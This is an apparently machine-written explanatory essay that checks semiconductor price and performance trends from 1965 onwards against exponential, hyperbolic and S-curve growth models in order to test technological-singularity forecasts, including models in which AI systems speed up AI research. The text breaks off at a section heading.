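# Is Semiconductor Progress Speeding Up or Slowing Down, and What Does That Say About Singularity Models?

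## Growth rates, absolute gains and the measures of chip progress

A technological singularity is a supposed future period in which technology advances too fast for people to foresee or keep up with. Some forecasters base their predictions of one on computer hardware, reasoning that if chips improve at an ever faster rate, and better chips help engineers design still better ones, the pace has no obvious limit. Critics reply that chip progress slowed years ago. Moore's law is the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. Richard Jones argues in *Moore's Law, past and future* that the law "has run its course" in its strict sense, but grants that the computing power available to the world is still rising.

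Both sides can be right, because they are often talking about different quantities. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis*, anyone who predicts a singularity has to supply a quantity, a reason to think its growth will accelerate, and a reason to think the acceleration will bring a break in human history. Chip data bear on the first two, and much of the confusion starts with the choice of quantity.

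### How chips are made and what a transistor costs

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. In the usual kind, current runs through a channel of silicon, and a metal gate turns the current on and off. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors (billions on a large modern chip) and the wiring between them. Manufacturers make chips in batches on a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 mm across. They shine light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, turn the pattern into physical structures, repeat this for each layer, and cut the finished wafer into chips.

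Some of those chips are defective, and the share that works is called the yield. A larger chip is more likely to fail because it has more area where a defect can occur. The National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) attributes the early limit on chip size to this problem, since yields dropped sharply and the cost per device rose sharply past a critical number of devices per chip.

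A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, describes the classic step from one node to the next as a 30% cut in the length of the smallest feature that a factory can print. Each feature then takes about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), so the density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, doubles. Node names such as "28 nm" or "2 nm" once tracked a real length on the transistor, but they became mere labels when manufacturers turned the channel on its side to form a fin, which Jones dates to 2012. To track real shrinkage, Jones multiplies the spacing between gates by the spacing between wires, which gives the smallest area that a transistor can occupy.

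The cost of making a transistor follows from these terms:

cost per transistor = wafer cost ÷ (transistors per chip × chips per wafer × yield)

In an invented example, a processed wafer costs $10,000 and holds 500 chips of 10 billion transistors each, and 80% of the chips work. A billion working transistors then cost $2.50. At the next node, density doubles, so 1,000 chips of the same design fit on a wafer, but the wafer costs $16,000. If the yield stays at 80%, a billion working transistors cost $2.00, only a fifth less than before, even though density has doubled. If the new process is still immature and the yield is 60%, they cost $2.67, which is more than at the old node.

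For decades wafer costs did not complicate the calculation in this way. Flamm rewrites the formula for cost per transistor as the cost per unit area of good silicon times the area per transistor, so chip size drops out. The first factor stayed roughly constant over long periods, and the second halved at each node. Until the mid-1990s a new node usually arrived every three years, which implies that cost per transistor fell 21% a year. The industry then moved to two-year nodes, which sped up the implied decline to almost 30% a year.

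### Growth rate and absolute gain

Suppose a quantity stands at 100 and grows by 40% in a year, a gain of 40. Years later it stands at 10,000 and grows by 15%, a gain of 1,500. The growth rate has fallen by more than half, and the doubling time has risen from about two years to about five, but the absolute gain is nearly forty times as large. Two people can therefore read the same figures correctly and disagree about whether the industry has slowed down or sped up, because one is looking at growth rates and the other at absolute gains.

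Whether the level or the growth rate matters more depends on what one wants to know. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the singularity, makes the case for watching the level in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006). He points out that when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, went from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and on to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the same doublings took it from 10 million to 80 million, and the effect on the world was far larger although the growth rate was the same. Kevin Kenny makes the case for watching the rate in a reader's comment on Ed Felten's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. A punched-card machine that did 100 operations a second transformed bookkeeping, Kenny notes, but nobody would notice another 100 operations a second on a machine that already does billions.

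Both observations are correct. But singularity models that predict acceleration are models of the growth rate, and a large absolute gain is very weak evidence about that rate, as the equations show.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

Write x for the level of some technology and dx/dt for the amount it gains per unit of time. In exponential growth the gain is proportional to the level:

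dx/dt = a·x

The growth rate is the constant a, and every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69/a. Money at fixed interest behaves like this.

In hyperbolic growth the gain rises more than in proportion to the level:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+ε), with ε greater than zero

Dividing by x shows that the growth rate is a·x^ε, so it climbs as x climbs. Starting from x₀, the solution is x = (x₀^(−ε) − a·ε·t)^(−1/ε). The bracket shrinks steadily with time, and when it reaches zero x becomes infinite. That happens at a definite date:

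t* = 1 / (a·ε·x₀^ε)

Since a·x₀^ε is the starting growth rate, the formula reaches infinity after 1/(ε × starting growth rate) years. With ε = 1 and starting growth of 2% a year, that takes 50 years.

It seems odd that a quantity could pass every finite level by a fixed date. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, work through a version in steps. A population of two grows at 2% a year, and each time it doubles, its growth rate doubles too. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, the second 17.33, the third 8.66, the fourth 4.33. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … comes to exactly 2, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2 × 34.65 = 69.3 years. Nine of them bring the population to 1,024, and by then only about seven weeks remain for all the rest. (The smooth equation gives 50 years because there the growth rate does not wait for a doubling to finish before it rises.)

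The best-known forecast from this equation dates from 1960, when Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and arrived at a "doomsday" of Friday 13 November 2026 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). By the 1970s, world population no longer followed the curve.

Doubling times can keep shrinking without growth becoming infinite at a finite date. If successive doublings take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so the quantity never becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Toby Ord, 2026) gives an equation that behaves this way, dx/dt = x·log(x), whose solution eventually outgrows every exponential but is finite at every date. Calling growth "faster than exponential" is therefore a weaker claim than calling it "hyperbolic".

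An S-curve, or logistic curve, has a ceiling K:

dx/dt = a·x·(1 − x/K)

When x is far below the ceiling K, the last factor is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. By the time x reaches a hundredth of K, the growth rate has fallen by only a hundredth of its initial value, which is too little to detect in any real data set. Until x reaches half of K, an S-curve is slowing down if measured by its growth rate, which falls from the start, but speeding up if measured by its absolute gains. Ord adds that a hyperbola may also be only the early part of a curve that later levels off, and that it can still be the best model for the stretch it fits.

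A falling growth rate doesn't prove that there is a ceiling either. If a quantity's yearly gain is proportional to the square root of its current level, the quantity grows roughly as the square of time. Its percentage growth rate then falls towards zero, even though the amount added each year keeps rising forever.

| Curve | Growth rate | Doubling times | Absolute gain | Shape on a log axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
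| Quadratic | falls | lengthen | rises | flattens, with no ceiling |
| Exponential | constant | equal | rises | straight line |
| Hyperbolic | rises | shrink, with a finite sum | rises | bends up to the vertical |
| S-curve | falls | lengthen, then doublings stop | rises, then falls | flattens to a ceiling |

The absolute gain rises in every row, at least at first. One would therefore expect a record number of transistors shipped or operations per second installed under all four, so such a record does not help to choose between them.

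### The hockey-stick illusion

Charts of computing power often look flat for decades and then rise steeply near the right-hand edge. Any exponential produces this bend, though many readers take it for the moment when progress took off.

On a linear axis, the last doubling always fills the top half of the chart, and the last three fill the top seven-eighths. If something doubles every two years and is plotted from 1965 to 2005, the line stays near the bottom until about 1999 and then turns up. If it is plotted from 1985 to 2025, the turn comes around 2019, and the 1999 value sits at about one eight-thousandth of the chart's height. The growth rate did not change in either year. The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) quotes the investor Steve Jurvetson as saying that if the same chart is plotted again five years later, the apparent knee also moves forward five years.

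In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, first posted in 2006, Kevin Kelly argues that an exponential curve looks nearly vertical just ahead of any point on it, and that Benjamin Franklin would have seen the same thing in 1800. He concludes that the singularity is an illusion that always appears just ahead of the observer. Kurzweil agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but replied that the same doubling matters more when the numbers are large.

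Kelly's objection holds against anyone who infers a singularity from the apparent bend in an exponential curve. It does not apply to hyperbolic growth, which goes to infinity at a specific date. It also does not fully refute Kurzweil. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes his "law of accelerating returns" as including the claim that the rate of exponential growth itself grows, which can be tested by checking whether doubling times are getting shorter.

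A logarithmic vertical axis shows whether the growth rate is changing. Each doubling takes the same height, so exponential growth is a straight line, faster-than-exponential growth bends upwards and slower-than-exponential growth bends over. The same check can be made without a chart by listing the dates at which the quantity reached 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 times its first level and comparing the gaps. An upward bend can be temporary. The Foresight Institute's *singularity or bust* describes how a move from one steady exponential to a steeper one appears as a curved stretch between two straight ones. On that stretch, the doubling times shrink but do not approach zero. The chip industry's move from three-year to two-year nodes was a change of this sort.

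Only the vertical axis should be logarithmic for this test. Roodman plots world output with both axes logarithmic and time counted as years remaining until 2050. On such a chart, a straight line represents hyperbolic growth that becomes infinite in 2050. The chart-maker has to pick the end date first, and the axis can never reach it. The chart is still informative, because the points will stray from the line if the date is badly chosen, but its straight line means something different from a straight line against ordinary time. Kelly's essay conflates the two kinds of line. It reproduces a chart on which Kevin Drum, a writer for the Washington Monthly, had extended the wrong kind of line up to the present, and Kurzweil was right to object to that extension.

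### Five measures that can move apart

All this assumes that we know which quantity to plot. For chips there are at least five candidates, and they have not improved at the same rate.

Density comes closest to what engineers mean by Moore's law, but it doesn't measure cost or speed. A denser chip may cost more to make. Until the mid-2000s, a smaller transistor ran faster at the same power per area, a rule known as Dennard scaling, but the rule then failed because chips could not shed the heat. Muehlhauser and Rieber report in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, stopped rising exponentially in 2004, while the number of transistors per chip kept climbing as manufacturers put several processor cores on each one.

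Manufacturing cost per transistor covers only what the factory spends on the wafer. Flamm leaves out assembly, packaging and testing, and the formula has no term for the cost of designing the chip.

The selling price includes the seller's profit, so in a shortage it can rise while the manufacturing cost falls. Economists usually adjust the price for quality. If this year's chip sells for the same amount as last year's and does twice the work, the quality-adjusted price has halved. The adjustment depends on what counts as work. Flamm found that a small set of chip characteristics explained nearly all the differences in speed between Intel processors, but that the weight of each characteristic varied dramatically from one test program to another.

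Most users care mainly about performance per dollar, the computing speed that a dollar spent on chips buys. It improves with both smaller transistors and better design, so it is weak evidence about the transistors alone. According to Jones, only a fraction of the improvement in Nvidia's H100 AI chip over earlier chips came from Moore's law. Much of the rest came from more efficient ways of representing numbers and doing arithmetic with them. The measure also leaves out the cost of electricity because it counts only the purchase price.

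The fifth candidate is total output, all the computing power that the industry makes in a year. It does not account for how much customers spend. If customers buy twice as many of last year's chips, total output doubles even though the technology has not improved.

Even for a single measure, the choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. In a second post, Felten observes that the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years while their hardware improved exponentially, and suspects that designing better machines may show the same diminishing returns. But chess ratings are logarithmic by construction, and Ord points out that the same record is exponential if one measures progress by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. This is mostly not a problem for chip data, because transistors, dollars and operations per second have natural units, but it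 becomes one when anyone converts those quantities into intelligence.

### Three kinds of singularity model

Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. For judging the chip record, three kinds of model matter:

- In an extrapolated hardware trend, the forecaster extends the past growth of computing power per dollar until machines match the human brain, sometimes adding that the growth rate will itself keep rising.
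- In economy-wide hyperbolic growth, the modeller fits a hyperbola to thousands of years of population or output, as Roodman did with world output since 10,000 BCE, for a median blow-up year of 2047.
- In feedback from AI doing research, AI systems do the work that improves AI systems, and the result depends on research returns, the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of the cumulative research effort.

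Hardly anyone who uses these models expects a literal infinity. Kurzweil says the singularity is a metaphor based on the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outsider cannot easily see, and Ord expects any real process to leave the curve before the date when it reaches infinity. People still disagree about whether growth rates can rise a long way first. Felten doubted it, arguing that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied under the same post that human population did for most of history, with annual growth rising from about 0.001% to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%.

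The most direct example of the third kind of model applied to chips is a toy example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and that Ord retells. Suppose that AI systems do all the work of keeping Moore's law going, and that they run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI systems then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite at year four. Ord objects that a new generation of chips takes some minimum time to design and build. With that limit, growth may still be faster than any exponential, but it cannot become infinite at a finite date.

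## 1965 to 2014: Moore's law and the claim that computing speeds up without limit

Solomonoff's example assumes a doubling time that comes from Moore's law, and that figure has changed more than once. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, first put it at one year in a trade magazine article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965).

Moore was writing about cost. At the time, the package around a chip cost far more than the silicon inside it, so adding components lowered the package cost per component. But it also lowered the share of chips that worked, and past some point the losses outweighed the saving. In 1965 each component was cheapest on a chip with about 50 of them, and Moore estimated that this number was doubling every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975, and he expected each component to cost a tenth as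 much in 1970 as in 1965.

Moore based his forecast on very little data. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, counts four real points on Moore's chart: 8, 16, 32 and 64 components for the years 1962 to 1965. Ten more doublings give his forecast of 65,536. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, stresses that Moore planned to reach that number simply by making larger circuits with existing feature sizes, so the forecast did not rely on smaller transistors.

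The forecast held up well. Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, found that complexity had roughly doubled every year since 1959, a 65,000-fold rise. Larger chip area accounted for a factor of 20, and finer lines, which raised density, for a factor of 32. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on wiring and insulation.

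Moore saw no reason for chip area or line width to depart from trend, but he thought cleverness was nearly used up and could add at most another factor of four. Larger area and finer lines alone had given a 640-fold gain in sixteen years, or a doubling every 1.7 years. He forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade, so the best-known version of Moore's law began as a prediction that growth would slow.

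The popular figure of 18 months appears in neither article. It fits the record of DRAM, the memory chips that hold a computer's working data. DRAM chips began at 1,024 bits in 1970, and their capacity then typically quadrupled every three years. Flamm describes 18 months as the mean of Moore's optimistic estimate in 1965 and his excessively pessimistic one in 1975.

### Why smaller also meant faster

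Both versions of Moore's law describe the number of components, but singularity arguments depend on speed. Dennard scaling connected component counts to speed. Moore noted in 1965 that a shrunken circuit can run faster for the same power per unit area, and in 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to design transistors to achieve this.

Suppose an engineer cuts both the voltage and every dimension of a transistor by 30%. The gate needs about half as much charge to switch, because its capacity to hold charge and the voltage have both fallen by 30%. The current also falls by 30%. Switching time is charge divided by current, so it drops to about 0.7 times what it was, and the transistor runs about 1.4 times as fast. Power is voltage times current, so it halves. The transistor's area also halves, so each square millimetre gives off as much heat as before.

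While the rule lasted, each process node gave designers twice as many transistors per square millimetre, each 1.4 times as fast, for no extra heat. That is about 2.8 times the raw switching capacity in the same area. At that rate, capacity per area doubles every two years if a new node arrives every three years, and every sixteen months if one arrives every two years. The claim that "computing speed doubles every two years" was therefore a loose statement of Moore's law but a roughly correct description of the machines people could buy.

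### The industry moves to a faster timetable

In the 1990s the time between nodes did shorten. American chipmakers had formed a research consortium, SEMATECH, because they feared Japanese producers had overtaken them, and the Defense Department paid half the cost. From 1992 the industry and its suppliers published a shared roadmap of what equipment the next generations of chips would need and when. According to Flamm, the 1994 edition was still based on a new node every three years. The 250 nm node then arrived a year early, and the 1997 edition scheduled the 180 nm node two years after it. The 1999 edition scheduled a return to the three-year cycle, but manufacturers ignored it and introduced 130 nm in 2001, again after two years.

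To explain the surge, Flamm points to competition from Korea and Taiwan as well as to the roadmap. He doubts that anyone can separate the effect of coordination from the effect of the announcement itself, since a supplier who believes the cycle is about to speed up has to speed up too. At a symposium reported in the National Research Council's *Economic Growth and Semiconductor Productivity* (2004), Randall Isaac of IBM said that the move to deep ultraviolet light for printing patterns had been easier than engineers feared, and that several other improvements had arrived at the same time. He thought the surge was probably unsustainable. None of these explanations involves faster computers speeding up research, which is the feedback that singularity models need.

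Prices fell much faster after the change, as Flamm's figures for quality-adjusted prices show. The halving times follow from the annual rates.

| Product | Period | Annual fall in price | Time for price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | 1975–1985 | 40.4% | 1.3 years |
| DRAM | 1985–1994 | 19.9% | 3.1 years |
| DRAM | 1991–1995 | 11.9% | 5.5 years |
| DRAM | 1995–1998 | 64.0% | 8 months |
| Microprocessors | 1975–1985 | 37.5% | 1.5 years |
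| Microprocessors | 1985–1994 | 26.7% | 2.2 years |
| Intel microprocessors | 1993–1995 | 47.0% | 1.1 years |
| Intel microprocessors | 1995–1999 | 61.6% | 9 months |

The faster timetable explains only part of this. Flamm calculated that moving from three-year to two-year nodes would raise the annual fall in DRAM cost from 30% to 41% if designers kept saving space as before. Prices actually fell by more than 60% a year. He attributed the rest to temporary factors, such as fierce competition, swings in demand and shorter product lives, and expected the annual decline to settle somewhere above 40%.

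Between 1991 and 1998, the halving time of memory prices fell from more than five years to eight months. Those years alone look like acceleration, but over the longer record prices fell fast, then slowly, then very fast, which is a poor basis for claiming steady acceleration. Writers on the singularity were drawing their curves just as the very fast stretch ended.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

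Many forecasts of this period did not require chip progress to accelerate. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) attributes the same argument to the roboticist Hans Moravec, Solomonoff and the writer Vernor Vinge. They argued that exponential improvement would make processing power beyond that of a human brain cheap within several decades, and that programmers with such hardware would probably produce human-level AI within another two decades. Human-level AI would therefore probably arrive before 2060. Vinge was more confident in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years.

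A slower growth rate pushes back the date in this kind of forecast but does not refute it. If the hardware has to improve a thousandfold, that takes ten doublings, which is twenty years if each doubling takes two years and forty if each takes four. Chip data are irrelevant to whether the software will follow within two decades.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, went further and let the machines join the research. His own model is less tidy than the version that Ord retells. Let c be the size of the computer science community, with machines included, so that c = 1 means the human community alone. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, starting at 1, and let R be the yearly spending on AI computers. R = 1 would be enough to buy, in one year at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community. Then:

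dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The first equation adds machines to the community as fast as the money can buy them. The second makes the growth rate of computing per dollar proportional to the number of researchers, human or artificial. Solomonoff took four years as the doubling time with human researchers alone, which fixes A at 0.693/4, or about 0.173. Combining the two equations gives:

dc/dt = A·(c² − 1)/2 + R

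The squared term makes the growth hyperbolic, and c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. This takes about four and a half years with R = 1, eleven with R = 0.1, and twenty-one with R = 0.01, so cutting the budget by 99% delays that date by only about seventeen years.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware to match one brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, enough to match the community, would have cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million after forty years. Spending $10 million a year (R = 0.1) from then on would lead to the "infinity point" in about eleven years, or around 2036. He wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations have broken down, and instead expected growth of at least a hundredfold over the eleven years. He acknowledged that his forecast depended on the cost of computing continuing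 to fall exponentially, which had so far required a series of radically new technologies. He had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered.

The most quoted version came from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996, in an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), who calls the idea a "speed explosion", quotes its premise that computing speed doubles every two *subjective* years of work. Once AI systems at the human level do the work, each doubling takes half as long by the calendar as the one before, just as in Ord's version of Solomonoff. After n doublings the elapsed time is:

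2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4·(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years

Ten doublings make the machines 1,024 times as fast and leave about a day and a half before the four years are up.

The sum is correct, but it assumes that only the speed of thought limits the work. Ord objected that a new generation of chips takes some minimum time. If a tenth of the original two years goes on things that faster thinking cannot speed up, such as building equipment and processing wafers, the thinking time shrinks from 1.8 years to 0.9, then 0.45 and so on, but every doubling still takes at least 0.2 years. Doubling times therefore level off at about ten weeks. Progress would be ten times as fast as before, but growth would be exponential again. The premise also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thinking as the one before, when in fact it takes more.

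After Yudkowsky repeated the premise on a mailing list, Leitl (1996) objected there, "Not true. We're in the saturation zone already." He was right that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, was lagging far behind. But his objection was badly timed as a general verdict, because the industry was just switching to two-year nodes and the price of memory was halving every eight months.

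Yudkowsky soon gave up the argument as a forecast. In a reply to the economist Robin Hanson headed *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback. As a scenario it "does not describe a plausible situation", since nothing justified extending the doubling time forever or assuming that AI systems would have exactly human abilities. His real case rested on software. He thought that a large enough project could build a greater-than-human intelligence on existing computers, so a slowdown in the semiconductor industry would be almost no evidence against his view.

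In a later post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from ten years in the future. He doubted that Moore's law would speed up anything like tenfold, because computing power was not the engineers' main constraint. This seems right. Between 1965 and 2014, faster chips gave human researchers better tools but did not make them think faster, so the past growth rate of computing can neither confirm nor refute Solomonoff's feedback.

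### Kurzweil's second exponent

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns does make a claim about the past. In Sandberg's account, it starts from the idea that an evolutionary process uses the methods produced at one stage to build the next, so its results improve exponentially. Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution in this respect. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, which adds "a second level of exponential growth". Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually exhausts its potential, and then a new method takes over.

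This produces a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate grows by a constant percentage, as in Ord's equation dx/dt = x·log(x). According to Kurzweil, computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years around the middle, and every year by the end.

When people point to a slowing chip industry, Kurzweil answers that new computing methods replace old ones. Computing moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and he sees the end of one curve as the normal start of another. The investor Steve Jurvetson describes the same pattern in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), where each technology follows an S-curve and the overall trend continues from one to the next, unaffected by depressions or world wars. But Jurvetson calls the long trend "a pure exponential", while Kurzweil says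 it bends upwards. A chain of S-curves can produce either result. If each technology improves at the same rate as the last, the trend is exponential. If each improves faster, the trend accelerates, and if the next one is late, it flattens. We can't tell from the theory which of these will happen, only from the data.

The researcher Ilkka Tuomi examined the data in 2002 and 2003 and denied that they showed steady exponential growth. Kurzweil replied by comparing two computers. The one he had used at MIT in 1967 cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions a second, while the one he had just bought cost $2,000 and ran a billion. If Tuomi was right, Kurzweil said, neither machine had ever existed. He accused Tuomi of trying to prove that progress in information technology was linear.

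Tuomi had not said that. Muehlhauser and Rieber, who reviewed the exchange, conclude that Tuomi used "exponential" strictly, to mean growth at a constant percentage rate, while Kurzweil used it very loosely. Kurzweil's example shows why the difference matters. If the old machine cost $3 million and the two machines were 36 years apart, computing per dollar rose about six-million-fold, doubling every 1.6 years on average. Tuomi did not need to dispute that rise. But two points give only an average, which fits a steady exponential, an accelerating curve and a slowing one equally well, so Kurzweil cannot use them to rebut Tuomi or to support a second exponent.

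### Six records of performance since the nineteenth century

A proper test needs a long series and a method that lets the growth rate move in either direction. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, supplied the method. Their data came from Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, who in 2006 had compiled measures of what information technology does, whatever device does it:

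- storage, from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks, per unit of volume and per dollar
- transmission, from single cables through coaxial to optical ones, in kilobits per second and in the same speed per kilometre and per dollar
- calculation, from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, in millions of instructions per second and per dollar

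Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. Each includes only machines that set a new record. Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to each series on a log scale, which assumes a constant growth rate.

Nagy and colleagues replaced the straight line with a family of curves:

y = (1 + λ·(α + β·t))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an exponential with growth rate β. A positive λ gives slower than exponential growth. A negative λ gives a hyperbola with growth rate β·y^(−λ), as in the hyperbolic equation above with ε = −λ. The doubling time on a hyperbola falls by 0.693 × |λ| years each year until it reaches zero. With λ at −0.05, for example, it would shorten by about three and a half years per century.

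They also dropped ordinary regression's assumption that each data point is independent evidence, an assumption that makes many trend lines look more certain than they are. Successive record-holders tend to fall on the same side of the trend because one good design leads to the next, so the model lets errors be correlated between points close together in time.

λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so doubling times had shrunk rather than stayed constant, as they would under a plain exponential. This is much better evidence for acceleration than a steep-looking chart or a comparison of two computers.

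The paper is far more cautious about what kind of acceleration it was. Each hyperbola implies a date of infinite performance, but the margins of error on those dates were too wide to be useful, and the paper notes that infinite performance is physically impossible. The paper also tries two other curves, Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a date that the computer chose, so that the growth rate changes only once.

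Nagy and colleagues compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable numbers. The pair of exponentials beat the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential did worse than the hyperbola in four, but they considered the differences too small to pick a winner. All the curves lie close together over the years with data and then "diverge wildly". They warned that their fits describe the past and may not predict the future, and that someone who allows one change of trend has no reason to rule out another.

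An appendix derives the family of curves from a model of innovation in which an invention is complete only when the last of its many requirements is in place. The formula follows from the statistics of these "last arrivals". Depending on how the arrival times are distributed, the model yields growth that is slower than exponential, exponential or hyperbolic, so it explains how acceleration could arise but gives no reason to expect it.

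### Nineteenth-century calculators and data that stop too soon

The good score of the paired exponentials is the most important result for a singularity model. If a technology's performance doubled every eight years until 1945 and every eighteen months from then on, its growth rate would have changed only once. But a hyperbola fitted to scattered records of that technology would show the doubling time falling every year towards zero, even during the decades when it was constant. If the true pattern continued, the doubling time would stay at eighteen months.

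Something like this may well have happened to the speed of calculation. The economist William Nordhaus, using his own measures of computer performance, found "a major break in the trend around World War II", when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. Nagy and colleagues do not interpret their break dates as technological revolutions, but they also did not fit a separate curve to the chip era, so their result cannot show that doubling times were still shrinking after 1965. The early data are also uncertain because mechanical calculators do not run instructions, so somebody has to convert their speed into instructions per second. If that conversion were off by a constant factor, all the early points would shift up or down together, changing how sharply the whole series appears to bend.

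Nineteenth-century machines do not fully explain the upward bend, since the one series that starts later also bends upwards. Kurzweil would reply that the old machines belong in the data, because his claim is about computing as a whole and the trend continues by one technology replacing another. That is a fair reply, but it makes the sample much smaller, because a century of data contains dozens of machines but only a handful of changes of technology. A forecast of further acceleration needs another such change, on time, to something that improves faster than chips did.

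Points near either end of the series have the most influence on how far a fitted curve bends. Koh and Magee published in 2006, so their data include the surge of the late 1990s and almost nothing from after clock speeds stopped climbing in 2004. Keeping only record-setters also makes a slowdown harder to see, because a complete stall sets no records and so adds no points.

Muehlhauser and Rieber later extended the Koh and Magee figures for instructions per second per dollar with newer processors. They found the trend "still exponential", though they judged this from a chart and ran no statistical test. The result counts against a collapse but doesn't support hyperbolic growth, which should by then have risen visibly above the exponential trend. They also found that the cost of a gigabyte on a hard drive had fallen exponentially for about thirty years until October 2011, when floods in Thailand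 destroyed factories. Prices then rose and afterwards stayed comparatively flat. Kurzweil's 2005 book had relied on the industry's 2002 roadmap to chart clock speeds for the years to 2016, and Muehlhauser and Rieber noted that actual speeds fell far short.

The accelerating curve still has defenders. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) adds one graphics chip, AMD's $270 RX 7600, to Kurzweil's chart of computing per dollar since 1900 and finds that it fits the double-exponential trend. The fitted curve has a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023, and the paper extends it to a roughly thousandfold gain by 2030, compared with tenfold on an ordinary exponential. One point is weak evidence, because a chart covering 123 years has such a large vertical range that a point can be off by several-fold and still appear close to the trend.

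A former chip designer who replied to the post applied the date-listing test to a public list of the cheapest computing available in each year. He found that performance per dollar rose a hundredfold in the six years from 1997 to 2003. The next hundredfold gain took nine years, to 2012, and the one after that took eleven, ending with the same AMD chip. The doubling time therefore lengthened from 0.9 years to 1.4 and then 1.7, as annual growth fell from about 115% to 67% and then 52%. Under either a hyperbola or a double exponential, doubling times would shorten. The list mixes different kinds of machine and uses sellers' prices as given, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

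## 2004 to 2018: did chip prices stop falling, or did the statistics fail?

The doubling times on that list begin to lengthen after 2003, around the time processor clock speeds stopped rising. The official price statistics later suggested that chips had almost stopped getting cheaper, but economists disagreed about whether this was true.

### Why clock speeds stalled

Dennard scaling only works if the voltage falls each time transistors shrink. To keep a low-voltage transistor fast, designers also have to lower its threshold, the gate voltage at which it switches on. But a little current leaks through the channel even when the transistor is off, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. The insulating layer under the gate had also become so thin that current leaked through it. By the early 2000s leakage was wasting a serious share of a chip's power, and manufacturers largely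 stopped lowering the voltage.

The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to its gate capacitance times the square of the voltage. If the transistor's dimensions shrink by 30% and the voltage stays the same, that energy falls by only 30%. If it also switches 1.4 times as often, as it would have under Dennard's rule, it draws as much power as before in half the area, so the chip gives off twice as much heat per square millimetre.

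Flamm dates the stall in clock speeds to 2003–2004. For more than a decade afterwards, Intel sold no processor rated above 4 GHz, or four billion cycles a second. IBM reached 5.5 GHz in 2012 with an elaborately cooled mainframe processor, but its next mainframe processors ran slower.

Flamm measured the effect with tests from SPEC, an industry consortium that times processors on a fixed set of programs. On single integer-arithmetic tasks, such as processing code or searching gene sequences, Intel's desktop processors improved by 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, by 33% from 2000 to 2004 and by 17% from 2005 to 2016. The doubling time rose from a year and a half to almost two and a half years, and then to more than four.

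By then manufacturers were putting several cores on each chip, but extra cores help only if programmers can divide the work among them. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, two cores run it 1.8 times as fast and eight cores 4.7 times as fast, but no number of cores will make it ten times as fast. Heat also limits how many cores can run at full speed together.

The slowdown was milder for work that divides easily. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) reports performance gains of 29% a year from 2004 to 2013 on a SPEC test that runs many tasks at once, down from 41% a year from 2000 to 2004 and 60% in the 1990s. Performance therefore kept rising on both kinds of test, but more slowly than before.

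### Smaller transistors on schedule, smaller gains from each

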